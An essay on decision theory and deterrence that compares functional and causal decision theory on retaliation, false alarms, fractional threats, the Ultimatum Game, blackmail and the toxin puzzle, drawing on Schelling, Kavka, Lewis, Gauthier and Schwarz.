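Successful deterrence also makes each alarm less trustworthy. If the attacker predicts perfectly and everyone is responsive, nobody attacks a retaliator, so every alarm she hears is false and she harms only innocent people. Suppose instead that the attacker predicts correctly 99% of the time, and that when nobody attacks, there is a 1% chance of a false alarm. An absorber is attacked 99 times in 100, so almost all of her alarms are real. A retaliator is attacked only once in 100 times and hears a false alarm almost as often, so about half of her alarms are false.

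### Uncertainty about who attacked

False alarms are one of three kinds of mistake in Baliga and colleagues' model of deterrence in cyberspace. The defender may also fail to notice an attack or blame the wrong attacker.

Defenders have blamed the wrong attacker, failed to recognize an attack and mistaken a simulated attack for a real one. In 1998, the US Department of Defense found intruders in military networks, attributed the attacks to Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to come from. The intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel, as Baliga and colleagues recount. When the Stuxnet worm made centrifuges malfunction at Iran's nuclear facility in Natanz, the Iranians blamed faulty parts, bad engineering or domestic sabotage for more than a year. In 2018, the Democratic National Committee told the FBI about an apparent Russian attempt to get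 into its voter database, but the hackers were working for the Michigan Democratic Party, which had hired them to simulate an attack.

The model has several potential attackers, at most one of whom gets an opportunity to strike. The defender sees a signal, such as the location of the servers or the style of the malicious code, and works out how likely each suspect is to be guilty. She benefits from hitting the guilty party and loses by hitting an innocent one, so she retaliates against a suspect only if the benefit is large enough given the chance that he is innocent.

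An attacker strikes if

xᵢ > Σₛ (πᵢˢ − π₀ˢ) rᵢˢ

Here xᵢ is attacker i's gain from attacking divided by the harm retaliation would do to him. The probability of signal s is πᵢˢ if he attacks and π₀ˢ if nobody does, and rᵢˢ is the probability that the defender retaliates against him after seeing that signal. The sum is the amount by which attacking raises his chance of retaliation. With the figures from the attack game, xᵢ is 20/50, so he holds back only if attacking raises that chance by at least 40 percentage points.

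Retaliation the attacker would suffer anyway, through somebody's mistake, does not deter him, which is why the formula subtracts it. If the defender would hit him half the time when he has done nothing, he has less to lose by attacking. False alarms therefore weaken deterrence as well as harming innocent people. Baliga and colleagues prove that reducing false alarms never increases attacks.

Several attackers can also make each other bolder. If one attacks more often, the defender suspects him more after any attack and the others less, so they face less retaliation and attack more too. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. North Korea was already a plausible suspect because of its earlier hacking.

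Better evidence can lead to more attacks. In one example, the defender faces a single attacker whose gain from attacking is a third of his loss from retaliation. She sees a warning after three quarters of his attacks, and a quarter of the time when he does nothing. She is willing to retaliate only if she thinks he is at least 50% likely to have attacked. In equilibrium, he attacks a quarter of the time, and she retaliates after two thirds of the warnings.

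Now suppose that a quarter of his attacks leave conclusive proof instead of an ambiguous warning. She retaliates whenever she has proof, but ambiguous warnings are now more likely to be false, so she would ignore them if he attacked at the old rate. Proof alone is too rare to deter him. In the new equilibrium, he attacks a third of the time, and she retaliates after only a third of the ambiguous warnings.

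This happens because the defender decides what to do separately after each signal. If she could commit to a policy, she could retaliate two thirds of the time after either proof or an ambiguous warning, and deter him as well as before. Yudkowsky and Soares cite as an advantage of FDT that its agents never expect to be worse off for receiving information. The example shows how this could help a defender, although the benefit depends on the attacker being able to predict her policy.

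Baliga and colleagues also study a defender who can commit in advance to a rule for retaliating. She is the closest in their model to a defender who follows FDT, because she considers how attackers will respond to the rule. Baliga and colleagues find that the commitment leads no attacker to strike more often, and that against each attacker there are some signals after which she retaliates at least as often as she would without it. But she should not always retaliate more after every signal.

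Their example has one attacker, whose gain may be small or large, and two kinds of warning, one much more informative than the other. Without commitment, the defender retaliates after half the warnings of each kind, which is too little to deter anyone. With commitment, she retaliates after three quarters of the informative warnings and ignores the uninformative ones. An attacker with little to gain now stays away, so the chance that an uninformative warning is false rises from one half to three quarters. Acting on such a warning then makes even less sense.

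*A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2019), a magazine-style summary of the research, recommends aggressive retaliation when it is clear who attacked and restraint when it is not.

The defender who lost 100.1 to false alarms could use this advice by retaliating only when a second source confirms the attack. This would cut the chance of harming an innocent party from 1% to 0.01%, but she would fail to confirm a fifth of real attacks. An 80% chance of retaliation is still enough to deter the attacker, because he would gain 20 and lose 40 on average. Her expected loss from false alarms falls from 100.1 to about 1, which makes a policy of retaliating worthwhile again.

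### A model of the defender or a guess from her group

An attacker can predict most people correctly without responding to what any one of them would do. Suppose 95% of the people in the defender's country absorb attacks, and the attacker knows only this about her. He forecasts that everyone there will absorb, attacks them all, and is right 95% of the time. If the defender's function returned "retaliate" instead of "absorb", he would make the same forecast and still attack. Under FDT she therefore compares −110 for retaliating with −100 for absorbing, and absorbs, as she would under CDT.

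In the formula for the break-even accuracy, p is the chance that the attacker predicts this defender correctly whichever response she would give. The stereotyping attacker's 95% is not that chance, because he is right about every absorber and wrong about every retaliator.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a way to tell a predictor from something merely correlated with the agent's choice, such as a lesion that makes people like smoking and also gives them cancer. A CDT agent would gladly bind herself in advance to take one box in Newcomb's problem, because that would change what the predictor finds, but she would see no point in binding herself not to smoke, because that would not remove the lesion. A defender can similarly ask whether privately binding herself to retaliate, before the attacker began to study her, would have made her safer. It would not have done so if the attacker knows only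 her nationality. The commitment must be private because an attacker who cannot read her character might still notice a public one.

The philosopher William MacAskill objects in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that FDT fails to recommend taking one box in most versions of Newcomb's problem, even though that recommendation is one of the main reasons to adopt the theory. A defender of FDT can reply that taking both boxes is correct when the predictor is only guessing from the agent's group. This reply is consistent, but it means that if most real attackers rely on stereotypes, FDT will mostly recommend absorbing their attacks.

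Many cases fall between a model of the defender and a stereotype. The two can be hard to separate when members of a group behave alike because they reason alike. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine ten agents who must each decide whether to spend $1,000 on voting. Each receives $1,000,000 only if all ten vote. If all ten follow FDT and know that they all do, each sees that the others are reasoning the same way, and they all vote.

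An attacker might have dealt with nine defenders who follow FDT and then meet a tenth in the same position. He has never studied her, but if the reasoning she shares with the nine had led them to absorb attacks without retaliating, he would expect her to do the same. His forecast therefore depends on the decision function she uses, even though he based it on other people's behavior. If the nine had instead absorbed attacks out of habit or because their law forbade retaliation, her reasoning would have had no bearing on what he saw.

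An attacker might also combine a stereotype with a rough impression of the defender herself. Her best choice then depends on how much her response would change the chance of an attack. Suppose he would attack her 95% of the time if she would absorb and 80% of the time if she would retaliate. With c = 10, her average loss is 95 if she would absorb and 88 if she would retaliate, so she should retaliate. If his impression of her were so vague that retaliating only lowered the chance to 90%, she would lose 99 on average by retaliating, so she should absorb.

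The defender often won't know how the attacker made his forecast. If he relied on a stereotype that her group absorbs attacks, her own policy could not have stopped him, so he is in effect unresponsive. With c = 10, she should retaliate if she thinks the chance that he modelled her accurately is more than one in eleven. Under FDT, she uses the probability she would have given before the attack, even though the attack itself is evidence that he did not model her accurately.

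MacAskill also objects that, under FDT, what is rational can depend on arbitrarily small changes to the world. For example, one extra line in the attacker's file might turn a stereotype into a crude model of the defender. This matters less if she is unsure of his methods, because the extra line only slightly changes the probability that he is modelling her, and so the value of retaliating. But if she knew exactly what was in the file, she would have to decide whether that line made his forecast depend on her decision, and FDT does not yet include a general method for doing so. A rough estimate of the probability will usually be enough when c = 10, but when c = 1,000 she would have to be more than 90% sure that he had modelled her before retaliating.

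## How much retaliation is enough?

A defender who retaliates against every attack does more than deterrence requires. If she retaliates with probability r, the attacker's average payoff from attacking is

g − rh = 20 − 50r

This is negative once r is above g/h, or 0.4. A defender who would retaliate 41% of the time therefore deters him just as well as one who would always retaliate.

As long as nobody attacks, she gets 0 under either policy. If an attack comes anyway, for example from an unresponsive attacker, she loses a further 10 if she always retaliates, but only about 4 on average if she retaliates slightly more than 40% of the time.

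Schelling (1980) derives the same threshold in *The Strategy of Conflict*. He points out that a threat, unlike a promise, burdens the person who makes it only when it fails, so an excessive threat does no harm if it works. In his example, the target gains 1 by defying a threat that isn't carried out and loses X if it is. The target gives way if the chance of punishment is above 1/(1 + X). The attacker in the attack game stands to lose 30 or gain 20, so X is 30/20 = 1.5 and the threshold is again 0.4. If the threat might fail for reasons unrelated to its size, the threatener does best with the lowest probability of punishment that still deters.

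Sometimes the only threat worth making is to retaliate some of the time. Suppose the defender loses 100 when she is attacked and another 1,000 if she retaliates, and 15% of attackers attack whatever she does. If she never retaliates, everyone attacks and she loses 100 on average. If she always retaliates, she deters the other 85% but still loses 165 on average. If retaliating 41% of the time is enough to deter them, her average loss falls to 76.5.

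She could get the same effect by always retaliating on a smaller scale. In the original game, a response that did 20.5 of harm and made her lose 4.1 would be equivalent to a 41% chance of the full response. Schelling explains that randomizing is a way to scale down a punishment that doesn't come in smaller sizes.

A smaller threat also does less damage by accident. Schelling's example is a watchdog that is more likely to bite innocent passers-by the readier it is to bite intruders. Similarly, if the defender who would lose 100.1 on average to false alarms responded to only 41% of alarms, she would lose about 41. That is less than the 100 the policy saves her, so it would be worthwhile again.

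### Predicting the odds

All this assumes that the attacker can predict the probability of retaliation but not the outcome of the draw. Suppose the defender rolls a die after an attack, and the attacker can foresee how it will land. He attacks in the 59% of cases in which she will absorb the attack, and she loses 59 on average. If she always retaliated, she would lose nothing. The same happens if she generates her random numbers by a method he can copy.

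A cruder attacker might predict only her more likely response. If she retaliates 41% of the time, he predicts that she will absorb the attack, so he always attacks. She would have to retaliate more than half the time to deter him.

She also has to follow the result of the die roll. Schelling warns that someone who threatens that she *may* act admits that the decision is still hers, which encourages her opponent to guess that she won't. He thinks such threats can work if the final decision is partly outside the threatener's control. They also remain credible after an opponent defies them and escapes punishment, because he has no more reason to feel safe than someone who has survived a round of Russian roulette. Under FDT, the defender doesn't need an outside mechanism if the attacker can see that she would follow the result of the roll.

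Even then, she should be careful about retaliating with a probability close to 0.4. If retaliation did 48 of harm to the attacker instead of 50, he would gain slightly by attacking a defender who retaliates 41% of the time, so he would attack her every time. Attackers also differ in how much they want to attack. Schelling says his calculation treats burglars as if there were two kinds, those who steal for money and respond to the odds, and those who steal for fun and ignore any threat of that size. If their motives varied more smoothly, each increase in the chance of punishment would deter a few more of them.

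When c is only 10, this is a strong reason to retaliate every time. Suppose a tenth of attackers are unresponsive. By always retaliating instead of retaliating 41% of the time, the defender loses another 5.9 each time one of them attacks, or 0.59 averaged over all attackers. A prevented attack saves her more than 100, so always retaliating is better if it deters six more attackers in a thousand. Fractional retaliation is mainly useful when the defender loses a lot by retaliating.

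### Accepting an unfair offer some of the time

Yudkowsky has suggested a similar rule for the Ultimatum Game, a bargaining problem. A proposer suggests how to divide 12 chips between himself and a responder, who can accept or refuse. If she refuses, neither gets anything, and they never play again. Under CDT, she accepts a single chip because one is better than none, and a proposer who knows this offers her only one. Refusing a low offer is like retaliating, because she gives up the chips she was offered and can benefit only if the proposer foresees the refusal.

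Suppose she thinks an even split is fair. If she accepted every offer, she would invite low ones. She could remove the incentive to make low offers by refusing anything below six, but Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* notes that two players who both did this would get nothing whenever their ideas of fairness differed even slightly.

Under Yudkowsky's rule, she accepts an unfair offer just rarely enough that the proposer gains nothing by making it. If he asks for seven chips and she accepts with probability 6/7, he gets 7 × 6/7 = 6 on average, the same as from an even split. She therefore accepts a 7:5 split with probability slightly under 6/7. For any unfair demand of k chips, the probability is slightly under 6/k. She has no reason to refuse more often, because each refusal loses her the chips he offered.

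| Proposer : responder | Chance that she accepts | Proposer's average | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 : 6 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 7 : 5 | just under 0.86 | just under 6 | just under 4.3 |
| 8 : 4 | just under 0.75 | just under 6 | just under 3 |
| 9 : 3 | just under 0.67 | just under 6 | just under 2 |

If she refused all unfair offers, both players would get 0 in every row but the first. Under the rule, a proposer who honestly thinks he deserves seven chips still gets nearly six on average, and she gets more than four. Her aim is to make sure that he does no better by asking for too much, not to hurt him.

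At exactly 6/7, the proposer would lose nothing on average by asking for more. In Arbital's version, which uses a $10 game, the chance of accepting an offer of q dollars is (5/(10 − q)) raised to the power 1.01. The responder then accepts $4 about 83% of the time, so the proposer averages $4.98, and slightly less if he offers $3.

The idea goes back to Yudkowsky's 2013 post *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, in which the players settle on a worse deal instead of randomizing. One player thinks a fair deal would give each of them 12, while the other thinks it would give her 11 and him 13. If talks break down, each gets 8. Agreeing to his deal would reward him for having a convenient idea of fairness. She can instead agree to a deal worth 10 to her and 11 to him, which is better for her than no deal but worse for him than accepting 12 each.

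Both versions waste something, and some waste may be unavoidable. According to *Ultimatum game*, Yudkowsky was responding to Stuart Armstrong's proof that any bargaining solution that wastes nothing gives the players an incentive to lie about what they want.

The penalty may also have to be steeper than the rule suggests. *Ultimatum game* considers a responder who accepts $3 out of $10 with probability 0.7, so offering $3 earns the proposer $4.90 on average. If more than one responder in 14 is a "dove" who accepts $3 with probability 0.9, and the proposer can't tell which kind he faces, he does better by offering $3 than by offering $5. Similarly, in the attack game, if a fifth of defenders always absorb attacks and the attacker can't tell which ones they are, the others have to retaliate at least half the time to deter him. If three fifths always absorb attacks, the others can't deter him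 even by retaliating every time.

### From offers to threats

The same method works for threats. The defender works out what the attacker would get from a fair outcome, and refuses to give in just often enough that he can't expect to get more by threatening her.

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. If neither swerves, both get −100. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 5. They could toss a coin to decide who swerves, which would be worth 2 to each of them on average. Suppose one driver refuses and insists on going straight. If the other driver swerves 97% of the time, the one who refused gets an average of 5 × 0.97 − 100 × 0.03 = 1.85, so he would have done better to toss the coin. The other driver gets about −4 on average, whereas if she never swerved she would get −100 every time someone tried this.

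In the attack game, the fair outcome for the attacker is 0, which he gets by leaving the defender alone. To keep his average from attacking below 0, she has to absorb attacks less than 60% of the time, which is the g/h threshold again.

The rule makes a much bigger difference in Mechanical Blackmail, where the blackmailer gains $1,000 if the agent pays and loses $1,000,000 if the agent refuses. Refusing once in 1,000 times is enough to make her lose $1 on average. If she blackmails the agent anyway, the agent loses $1,999 on average, instead of the $1,000,000 it would lose by always refusing. The break-even rate of mistaken blackmail therefore rises from one in 1,000 to about one in two. As before, this works only if the blackmailer can predict the odds but not the draw.

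These calculations require the defender to know what the other side stands to gain and lose. If she has no idea, she can't tell what probability would be high enough, so it is safer to refuse or retaliate every time.

Arbital recommends refusing blackmail at least often enough to remove the blackmailer's expected gain, but presents this as the spirit of the theory, not a proven result. In the attack game, a defender who follows FDT can calculate her best r if she knows how the attacker responds to it. For the Ultimatum Game between two such agents, nobody has derived the even split from the theory, and Yudkowsky adds the idea of fairness as a separate assumption.

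### Disagreements about what is fair

Fairness is easy to judge in the attack game because the attacker has no claim to the 20. In real disputes, both sides may think they are the victim. For example, two countries might each believe they own the same strip of land and treat the other's advance as an attack. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, argues that we have no strong reason to expect even very advanced AI systems to agree on what is fair. He calls existing proposals for dealing with incompatible demands promising, but thinks they have problems with incentives and the credibility of commitments.

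The more the two sides disagree, the more they lose. Suppose the proposer and the responder each honestly believe they deserve eight of the 12 chips. He asks for eight. She thinks he deserves four, so she accepts slightly less than half the time. On average, he gets just under four chips, she gets just under two, and they waste the other six or so. If each thought they deserved nine, they would waste about eight. When the disagreement is large enough, the rule is not much better than refusing every unfair offer.

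After many refusals, she might wonder whether her standard is wrong. If she lowers it because others keep making low offers, they can exploit her by being stubborn, but if she never changes it, she and an honest opponent will go on wasting chips. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post replies that only some ways of revising a standard can be exploited. For instance, it seems safe for her to lower her standard if she learns that the proposer did most of the work to earn the chips, as long as he can't fake the evidence.

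Second offers cause a similar problem. If the proposer asks for 11 chips, she accepts with a probability of about 6/11. If he can follow a refusal with an even split, which she is sure to accept, he averages about 8.7 chips. To prevent this, she has to treat her first refusal as final. But he might improve his offer for a good reason, such as learning that the chips are worth more to her than he thought, and then she would be turning down a fair deal.

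An attacker who can strike repeatedly could exploit a defender who rolled the die only once. He would attack once to learn how it had landed, then keep attacking if she didn't retaliate. She can prevent this by rolling again after every attack.

### A worse threat instead of a likelier one

The attacker's calculation depends on r multiplied by h, so the defender could also deter him by keeping r low and making retaliation more harmful. If she would retaliate only once in 100 times, h would have to exceed 2,000.

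The philosopher David Lewis (1986), in *Buy like a MADman, use like a NUT*, describes the reasoning behind mutual assured destruction (MAD). An attacker may doubt that a country would destroy his cities in reply to a nuclear attack, but if the destruction would be vast enough, even a small chance that the country would retaliate in blind anger should deter him.

If the defender's losses from retaliating rose in proportion to the harm she inflicted, the two approaches would be equivalent for her. A 1% chance of losing 400 and a 40% chance of losing 10 both give an expected loss of 4. But they are equivalent only if she counts nothing but her own losses. Lewis objects that if deterrence fails under MAD, the commander can do nothing to protect his country and is supposed to carry out a massacre that serves no purpose. Making retaliation more likely helps to deter the enemy, but it also raises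 the chance of what Lewis considers the most wicked act anyone could commit.

The rival approach, which Lewis calls NUTS (for "Nuclear Use Theorists"), is to plan a response that would be worth carrying out once an attack has happened, such as destroying the enemy's remaining missiles. This makes the threat credible, but it requires forces so effective against missiles that each side is tempted to strike first.

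Lewis thinks that a country can avoid both sets of risks if its enemy is cautious enough. A sensible burglar stays away from a house with a tiger in it, even if someone tells him the tiger is tame, and he doesn't calculate what it is likely to do. Likewise, the existence of the weapons may deter a pessimistic enemy, whatever the country intends to do with them. Lewis therefore recommends a modest arsenal and no threat to destroy cities. If deterrence fails, he thinks the country should use its remaining weapons to limit further damage, while sparing as many of the enemy's people as it can.

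This would let a defender deter attacks without being disposed to retaliate pointlessly, but only if the attacker is unsure how she decides. The burglar stays away because he doesn't know the tiger, but the attacker in the attack game has studied the defender.

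## What else could explain carrying out costly retaliation?

People retaliated even when it left them worse off long before anyone proposed FDT, so a defender who does this may have other reasons. She may have bound herself in advance to retaliate, or want to protect her reputation. She may be carrying out a plan that made sense when she adopted it, or she may want revenge. Any of these would deter an attacker who knew about it. FDT adds something only where a defender would benefit from being disposed to retaliate and nothing else would lead her to do it.

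### Tying one's hands

The most direct way to make retaliation credible is to make backing down impossible or expensive. Suppose the defender deposits 11 with a lawyer before any attack, and the lawyer will give it away if she absorbs an attack and return it otherwise. If attacked, she gets −110 by retaliating and −111 by absorbing the attack, so she retaliates under plain CDT. An attacker who knows about the deposit therefore leaves her alone.

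She could also let someone or something else retaliate for her. In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, Kavka mentions two kinds of "retaliation agent" that conflict theorists have considered: a person known to have a strong desire to punish the offence, and a machine that retaliates automatically.

A defender can also arrange things in advance so that it will want to retaliate. *'Blunt Not the Heart, Enrage It'*, an article on the psychology of revenge in deterrence, describes how some states station small groups of advisers in an ally's territory as a tripwire. The advisers could do little to defend it, but their deaths would make the country that sent them angry enough to go to war.

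For any of these to work, the defender has to foresee the kind of attack she might face and set up the device in time, and the attacker has to know about it. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, a doomsday machine retaliates automatically and irreversibly, but it deters nobody because the other side doesn't know it exists. Against a predictor, she may have to act even earlier, because a deposit she makes today can't affect a prediction based only on a file he compiled last year.

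Commitment devices also cost money. If half of all attackers are unresponsive, a deposit that deters the other half cuts the defender's average loss from 100 to 55, so she should be willing to pay up to 45 to arrange it. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, points out that a CDT agent has to pay to limit her options. An FDT agent would freely choose whatever she would have wanted to commit herself to, which he calls "costless commitment". In this example, she would also lose 55 on average, but without paying for a deposit.

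The commitment costs her nothing only if the attacker can tell how she decides. Topper accepts that it works better the more accurately the attacker predicts her. An attacker who could read a contract but not judge her character would not know that she was willing to retaliate, so she would have to make the deposit like anyone else.

Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, considers whether an ideally rational agent could bind herself without any outside device. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued in 2004 that she would need this ability to deal with certain puzzles about infinity, and Schwarz is somewhat sympathetic. On his account, however, a bound agent carries out her plan blindly when the time comes, without deciding anything. He concludes that a rational agent might end up taking one box in Newcomb's problem, but that she couldn't rationally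 decide to. By the same reasoning, a rational defender might end up retaliating without rationally deciding to.

The attacker wouldn't care about the difference. But a defender must bind herself before the attack, which may take her by surprise. Schwarz therefore discusses a more general kind of commitment, which the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn endorses for Newcomb's problem. An agent could bind herself now to take one box in any such problem she might ever face. She could go further and bind herself always to act as agents who do well in her situation are disposed to act. At that point, she might as well say that she does so deliberately and not blindly. Schwarz places FDT among the theories one reaches this way.

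Such a broad commitment can backfire. In Schwarz's variant, Newcomb's Revenge, a demon works out what the agent would do in the original Newcomb problem and puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if she would take both boxes there. Everyone takes both boxes in the new problem, but people who would take one box in the original get $1,000, while people who would take both get $1,001,000. Schwarz sees no reason to think that the new problem is more far-fetched than the original.

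A retaliator could run into something similar. A trader who is afraid of quarrels might offer a deal worth 100 only to people who he predicts would absorb an attack. If the defender is as likely to meet him as to meet a responsive attacker, and both predict perfectly, she gains nothing by being a retaliator. FDT lets her account for this, because the trader's prediction also depends on what her function returns for "attack", but she needs a rough idea of how common such traders are. A commenter on Schwarz's post argued that people reward trustworthiness all the time, whereas revengeful demons are rare. That is plausible for keeping promises but less obvious for retaliation, since plenty of people avoid those who are vindictive.

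### Reputation

The attack game has no audience and no second round. Suppose instead that the defender expects one more attacker, who will hear what she did to the first. Retaliating against the first attacker loses her 10. If it lowers the chance of the second attack by more than ten percentage points, it saves her more than 10 on average, so retaliating is locally worthwhile and CDT recommends it. If she expects ten such attackers, retaliating only has to lower the chance of each attack by more than one percentage point.

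People sometimes create this kind of incentive on purpose. Lewis (1984), in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, notes that someone may stake her reputation on a threat to make it more credible. Retaliating is then not paradoxical, because it protects her reputation.

Much everyday retaliation is probably like this. Kavka warns that such cases can make one-off retaliation look more sensible than it is. People are used to settings such as criminal punishment, where failing to carry out one threat weakens the next, and they may apply the same intuitions when there is no next threat. This is a reason to be suspicious if FDT's verdict on the attack game seems obviously right.

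In the attack game there is no later attacker to deter, so reputation gives the defender no reason to retaliate. The same is true in a longer series of attackers if everyone knows how long it is. If there will be exactly ten, she has no reputation to protect when she meets the tenth, so she will absorb his attack whatever she did before. Retaliating against the ninth therefore can't deter the tenth, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier attacker, back to the first. This reasoning fails if nobody knows which attacker will be the last, or if attackers suspect that she may retaliate regardless. But that suspicion is reasonable only if some people do retaliate regardless, and reputation doesn't explain why they do.

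Topper tries to extend the idea of reputation to a single encounter. He argues that if other people can partly see how an agent makes her choices, then what she plans to do in this round affects her reputation in this round. But he skips over what CDT and FDT disagree about. Ordinarily, people see or hear that a defender has retaliated, and this causes later attackers to stay away. In a single encounter, she can describe her retaliation as protecting her reputation only if she may count the attacker's prediction as a reason to retaliate even though her act didn't cause it, which a defender of CDT denies.

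### Carrying out a rational plan

During the Cold War, several philosophers argued about whether it could be rational to intend to retaliate but irrational to do it. Kavka calls the nuclear version a "special deterrent situation". The defender correctly believes that she probably can't prevent an extremely harmful and unjust attack unless she intends to respond by harming innocent people, and that this intention would very likely work. The stakes are so high that weighing the harms by their probabilities clearly favours having the intention. But if the attack came anyway, she would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

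Kavka then sets out a parallel problem about rationality, of which the attack game is a small example. Each of these claims looks true, but they can't all be:

- It would be irrational to retaliate after an attack, because it does harm without enough benefit to make up for it.
- It is rational to form the intention to retaliate, because nothing else will reliably prevent the attack.
- If it would be irrational to do something, it is irrational to intend to do it.

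Kavka rejects the last claim. Intentions can have what he calls autonomous effects, which don't depend on anyone carrying them out, and deterrence is one of these. The intention to retaliate can therefore be worth having even though retaliating is not worth doing. He thinks a fully rational defender can't form this intention just by pledging to retaliate, and must first make herself less rational by exposing herself to influences that will change her values. He compares her to a lazy but ambitious student who enrols at a fine college in the hope that the other students' habits will rub off on him. This is another commitment device, with the defender's future self as the retaliation agent, and it takes as much foresight as the others.

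The philosopher David Gauthier rejected the first claim. In *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984), he argued that if it is rational to adopt a deterrent policy, it is also rational to do what the policy requires when deterrence fails. He accepted that retaliating would do more harm than good by the defender's own values. According to Dworkin's *Nuclear Intentions* (1985), Kavka and Lewis treated making a threat and carrying it out as logically independent questions, while Gauthier and Dworkin thought that someone who is justified in making the threat needs no separate justification for carrying it out.

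Kavka finds four arguments in Gauthier's paper and answers each. Gauthier argues that if retaliating were irrational, rational agents would be unable to form the intention they need. Kavka replies that they can form it by making themselves partly irrational. Gauthier objects that the same person would then count as both rational and irrational. Kavka answers that this is not incoherent, because she would be rational and irrational at different times.

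Gauthier also held that a rational agent assesses whole plans instead of single acts. Kavka grants that following plans has general advantages, such as saving time and making coordination easier. But he argues that a rational person is prepared to change a plan when a lot is at stake and she has learned something important. When deterrence fails, she learns that the plan can no longer deliver the benefit she adopted it for. This disagreement closely resembles the dispute over FDT's updateless way of judging policies.

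Gauthier's remaining argument was that rational agents would do better if it were rational to retaliate. Kavka grants that they might, but denies that this shows retaliation is rational. Suppose a billionaire gave a fortune to everyone with some clearly irrational trait. It might then be rational to acquire the trait, but the trait and the acts it led to would still be irrational.

But the billionaire pays people for having the trait, whatever they do with it, whereas the attacker cares only about what the defender would do if he attacked. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on this distinction when they claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in fair dilemmas, those in which the outcome depends only on what the agent does or would do in the dilemma. Schwarz replies that this reading of "depends" is tailored to FDT. A defender of CDT would say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair either, because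 the outcome also depends on what is already in the box, which the agent can't control.

Lewis sides with Kavka, but his reply to Gauthier is simpler. He argues that forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different actions, so one can consistently approve of one and condemn the other. He holds that it may be rational to commit oneself to irrational behaviour. Sadly, he adds, the action one should perform may cause the one that one shouldn't. Parfit (2001) also rejects Gauthier's view, arguing that it can be rational to give oneself a disposition and still be irrational to act on it.

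In a footnote, Lewis raises a better objection to his own view than the ones he attributes to Gauthier. To implant an intention to retaliate in herself, the defender would have to implant a desire that will motivate her to do it. Retaliating would then satisfy a desire she really has, so it would be rational after all. Lewis answers that it would be rational only in a minimal sense, because the new desire would not fit with her other desires and acting on it would not serve them as a whole.

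The moral version of the question also depends on how likely the defender is to have to act. Pruss (2025), in *Nuclear deterrence, part I*, imagines someone in a maze of lethal traps who can escape only by instantly obeying an expert over headphones. She has to dispose herself to do whatever he says, even shoot an innocent person. Pruss thinks she may do this if she is morally certain that he is benevolent and will never give such an order. He is unsure whether she may if there is a 10% chance that the expert is less benevolent. A leader who disposes himself to retaliate is in a position more like the second case, since he can rarely be morally certain that deterrence will work.

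### The toxin puzzle and the two farmers

Kavka thinks one example settles the matter against Gauthier. Someone offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you very ill for a day. The people making the offer can tell what you intend, and they pay in the morning, before you are due to drink. Once you have the money, drinking the toxin would gain you nothing, and Kavka thinks it would surely be irrational, even though you had a very good reason to form the intention.

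FDT seems to imply that you should drink the toxin. A person who understands herself can't sincerely intend tonight what she knows she won't do tomorrow. Her intention at midnight therefore depends on her forecast of what she will decide in the afternoon, and an accurate forecast depends on what her decision function returns. If it returns "don't drink", she doesn't get the money. Many people will regard this implication as a good reason to reject FDT. But it would be odd to accept what FDT implies about retaliation and reject what it implies here, because drinking the toxin and retaliating are both losses that the agent takes after she has already gained or missed the benefit.

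In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) makes a similar argument about two farmers. The first farmer's crops ripen a week before the second's, and both would do better if they helped each other harvest. The second farmer will help the first only if he expects help in return. But the first is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, has no particular feeling for his neighbour, and is a poor liar. If, after being helped, he considers only what will happen from then on, he will leave without returning the help. The second farmer can work this out, so both harvest alone.

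Gauthier thinks such a farmer is wrong about his reasons. The farmer can't choose both to give a sincere assurance and to break it, because giving one involves intending to keep it. Giving the assurance and keeping it is the best course of action he can choose as a whole. That gives him sufficient reason to help when the time comes, even though he would then do better to leave.

Someone might object that the balance of reasons shifts, so that the whole course of action matters most when the farmer gives his assurance and the remaining consequences matter most later. Gauthier replies that a farmer who knew his reasons would shift would also know that he wasn't going to help. His assurance would then be insincere, and he would have to harvest alone.

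By 1994, however, he had narrowed his theory. The 1984 version covered both assurances and threats of retaliation, while the later version counts only assurances as rational to carry out. A farmer who receives help and returns it is still better off than if he had never offered. But a defender who retaliates after her plan fails to deter an attack gets −110, which is worse than the −100 she would have got if she had never planned to retaliate and had absorbed the attack.

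This difference doesn't matter under FDT, because the defender counts the attacks her policy would have prevented whether or not she herself benefits from it. FDT agrees with Gauthier's 1984 position and goes further than his 1994 position. Schwarz noted that FDT closely resembles the proposal in Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement*, and complained that Yudkowsky and Soares did not mention it.

Unlike FDT, though, Gauthier's argument depends on an earlier intention. He argues that if an agent has good reason to form an intention, it is rational to act on it. A defender who had never thought about being attacked until it happened would have no plan to carry out, so Gauthier's argument would give her no reason to retaliate. Under FDT, she should still retaliate if the attacker could have predicted what she would decide.

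### Wanting revenge

A defender might also retaliate because she enjoys it. Schwarz points out that a designer can make an agent resist blackmail by changing what it cares about, without changing its decision theory. If Donald, the blackmail victim in his example, has enough pride, he would rather take Stormy down with him than pay her. Refusing is then rational under CDT, and Stormy has no reason to blackmail him. Schwarz says that if he wanted to design a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build one that follows CDT and cares what happens to others.

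In the attack game, suppose the defender gets satisfaction worth 12 from harming someone who has attacked her. Retaliating then leaves her with −98 and absorbing the attack leaves her with −100, so she retaliates under CDT, and an attacker who knows this stays away. The satisfaction has to be worth more than 10, or she won't retaliate, and less than 110, or she would hope to be attacked.

This changes the payoffs, so it doesn't show what a defender should do if she only wants to minimize her losses. But it is a very plausible explanation of why people actually retaliate.

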